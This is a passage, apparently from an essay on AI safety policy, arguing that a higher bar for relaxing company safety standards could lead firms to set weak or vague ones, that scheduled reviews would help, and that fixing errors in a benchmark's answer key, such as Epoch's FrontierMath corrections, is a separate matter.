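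Chen and Eraslan found that binding precedent changes how courts make the first decision, and a higher bar for loosening standards would probably change how companies set them. Companies that knew they could hardly ever relax a standard might adopt a weak one or describe it vaguely. Scheduled reviews would help by letting a company drop a safeguard that outside evidence had shown to be unnecessary. The higher bar shouldn't apply to correcting errors in a test's answer key. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath raised models' scores without making the test more lenient, because the models had been losing points for right answers.
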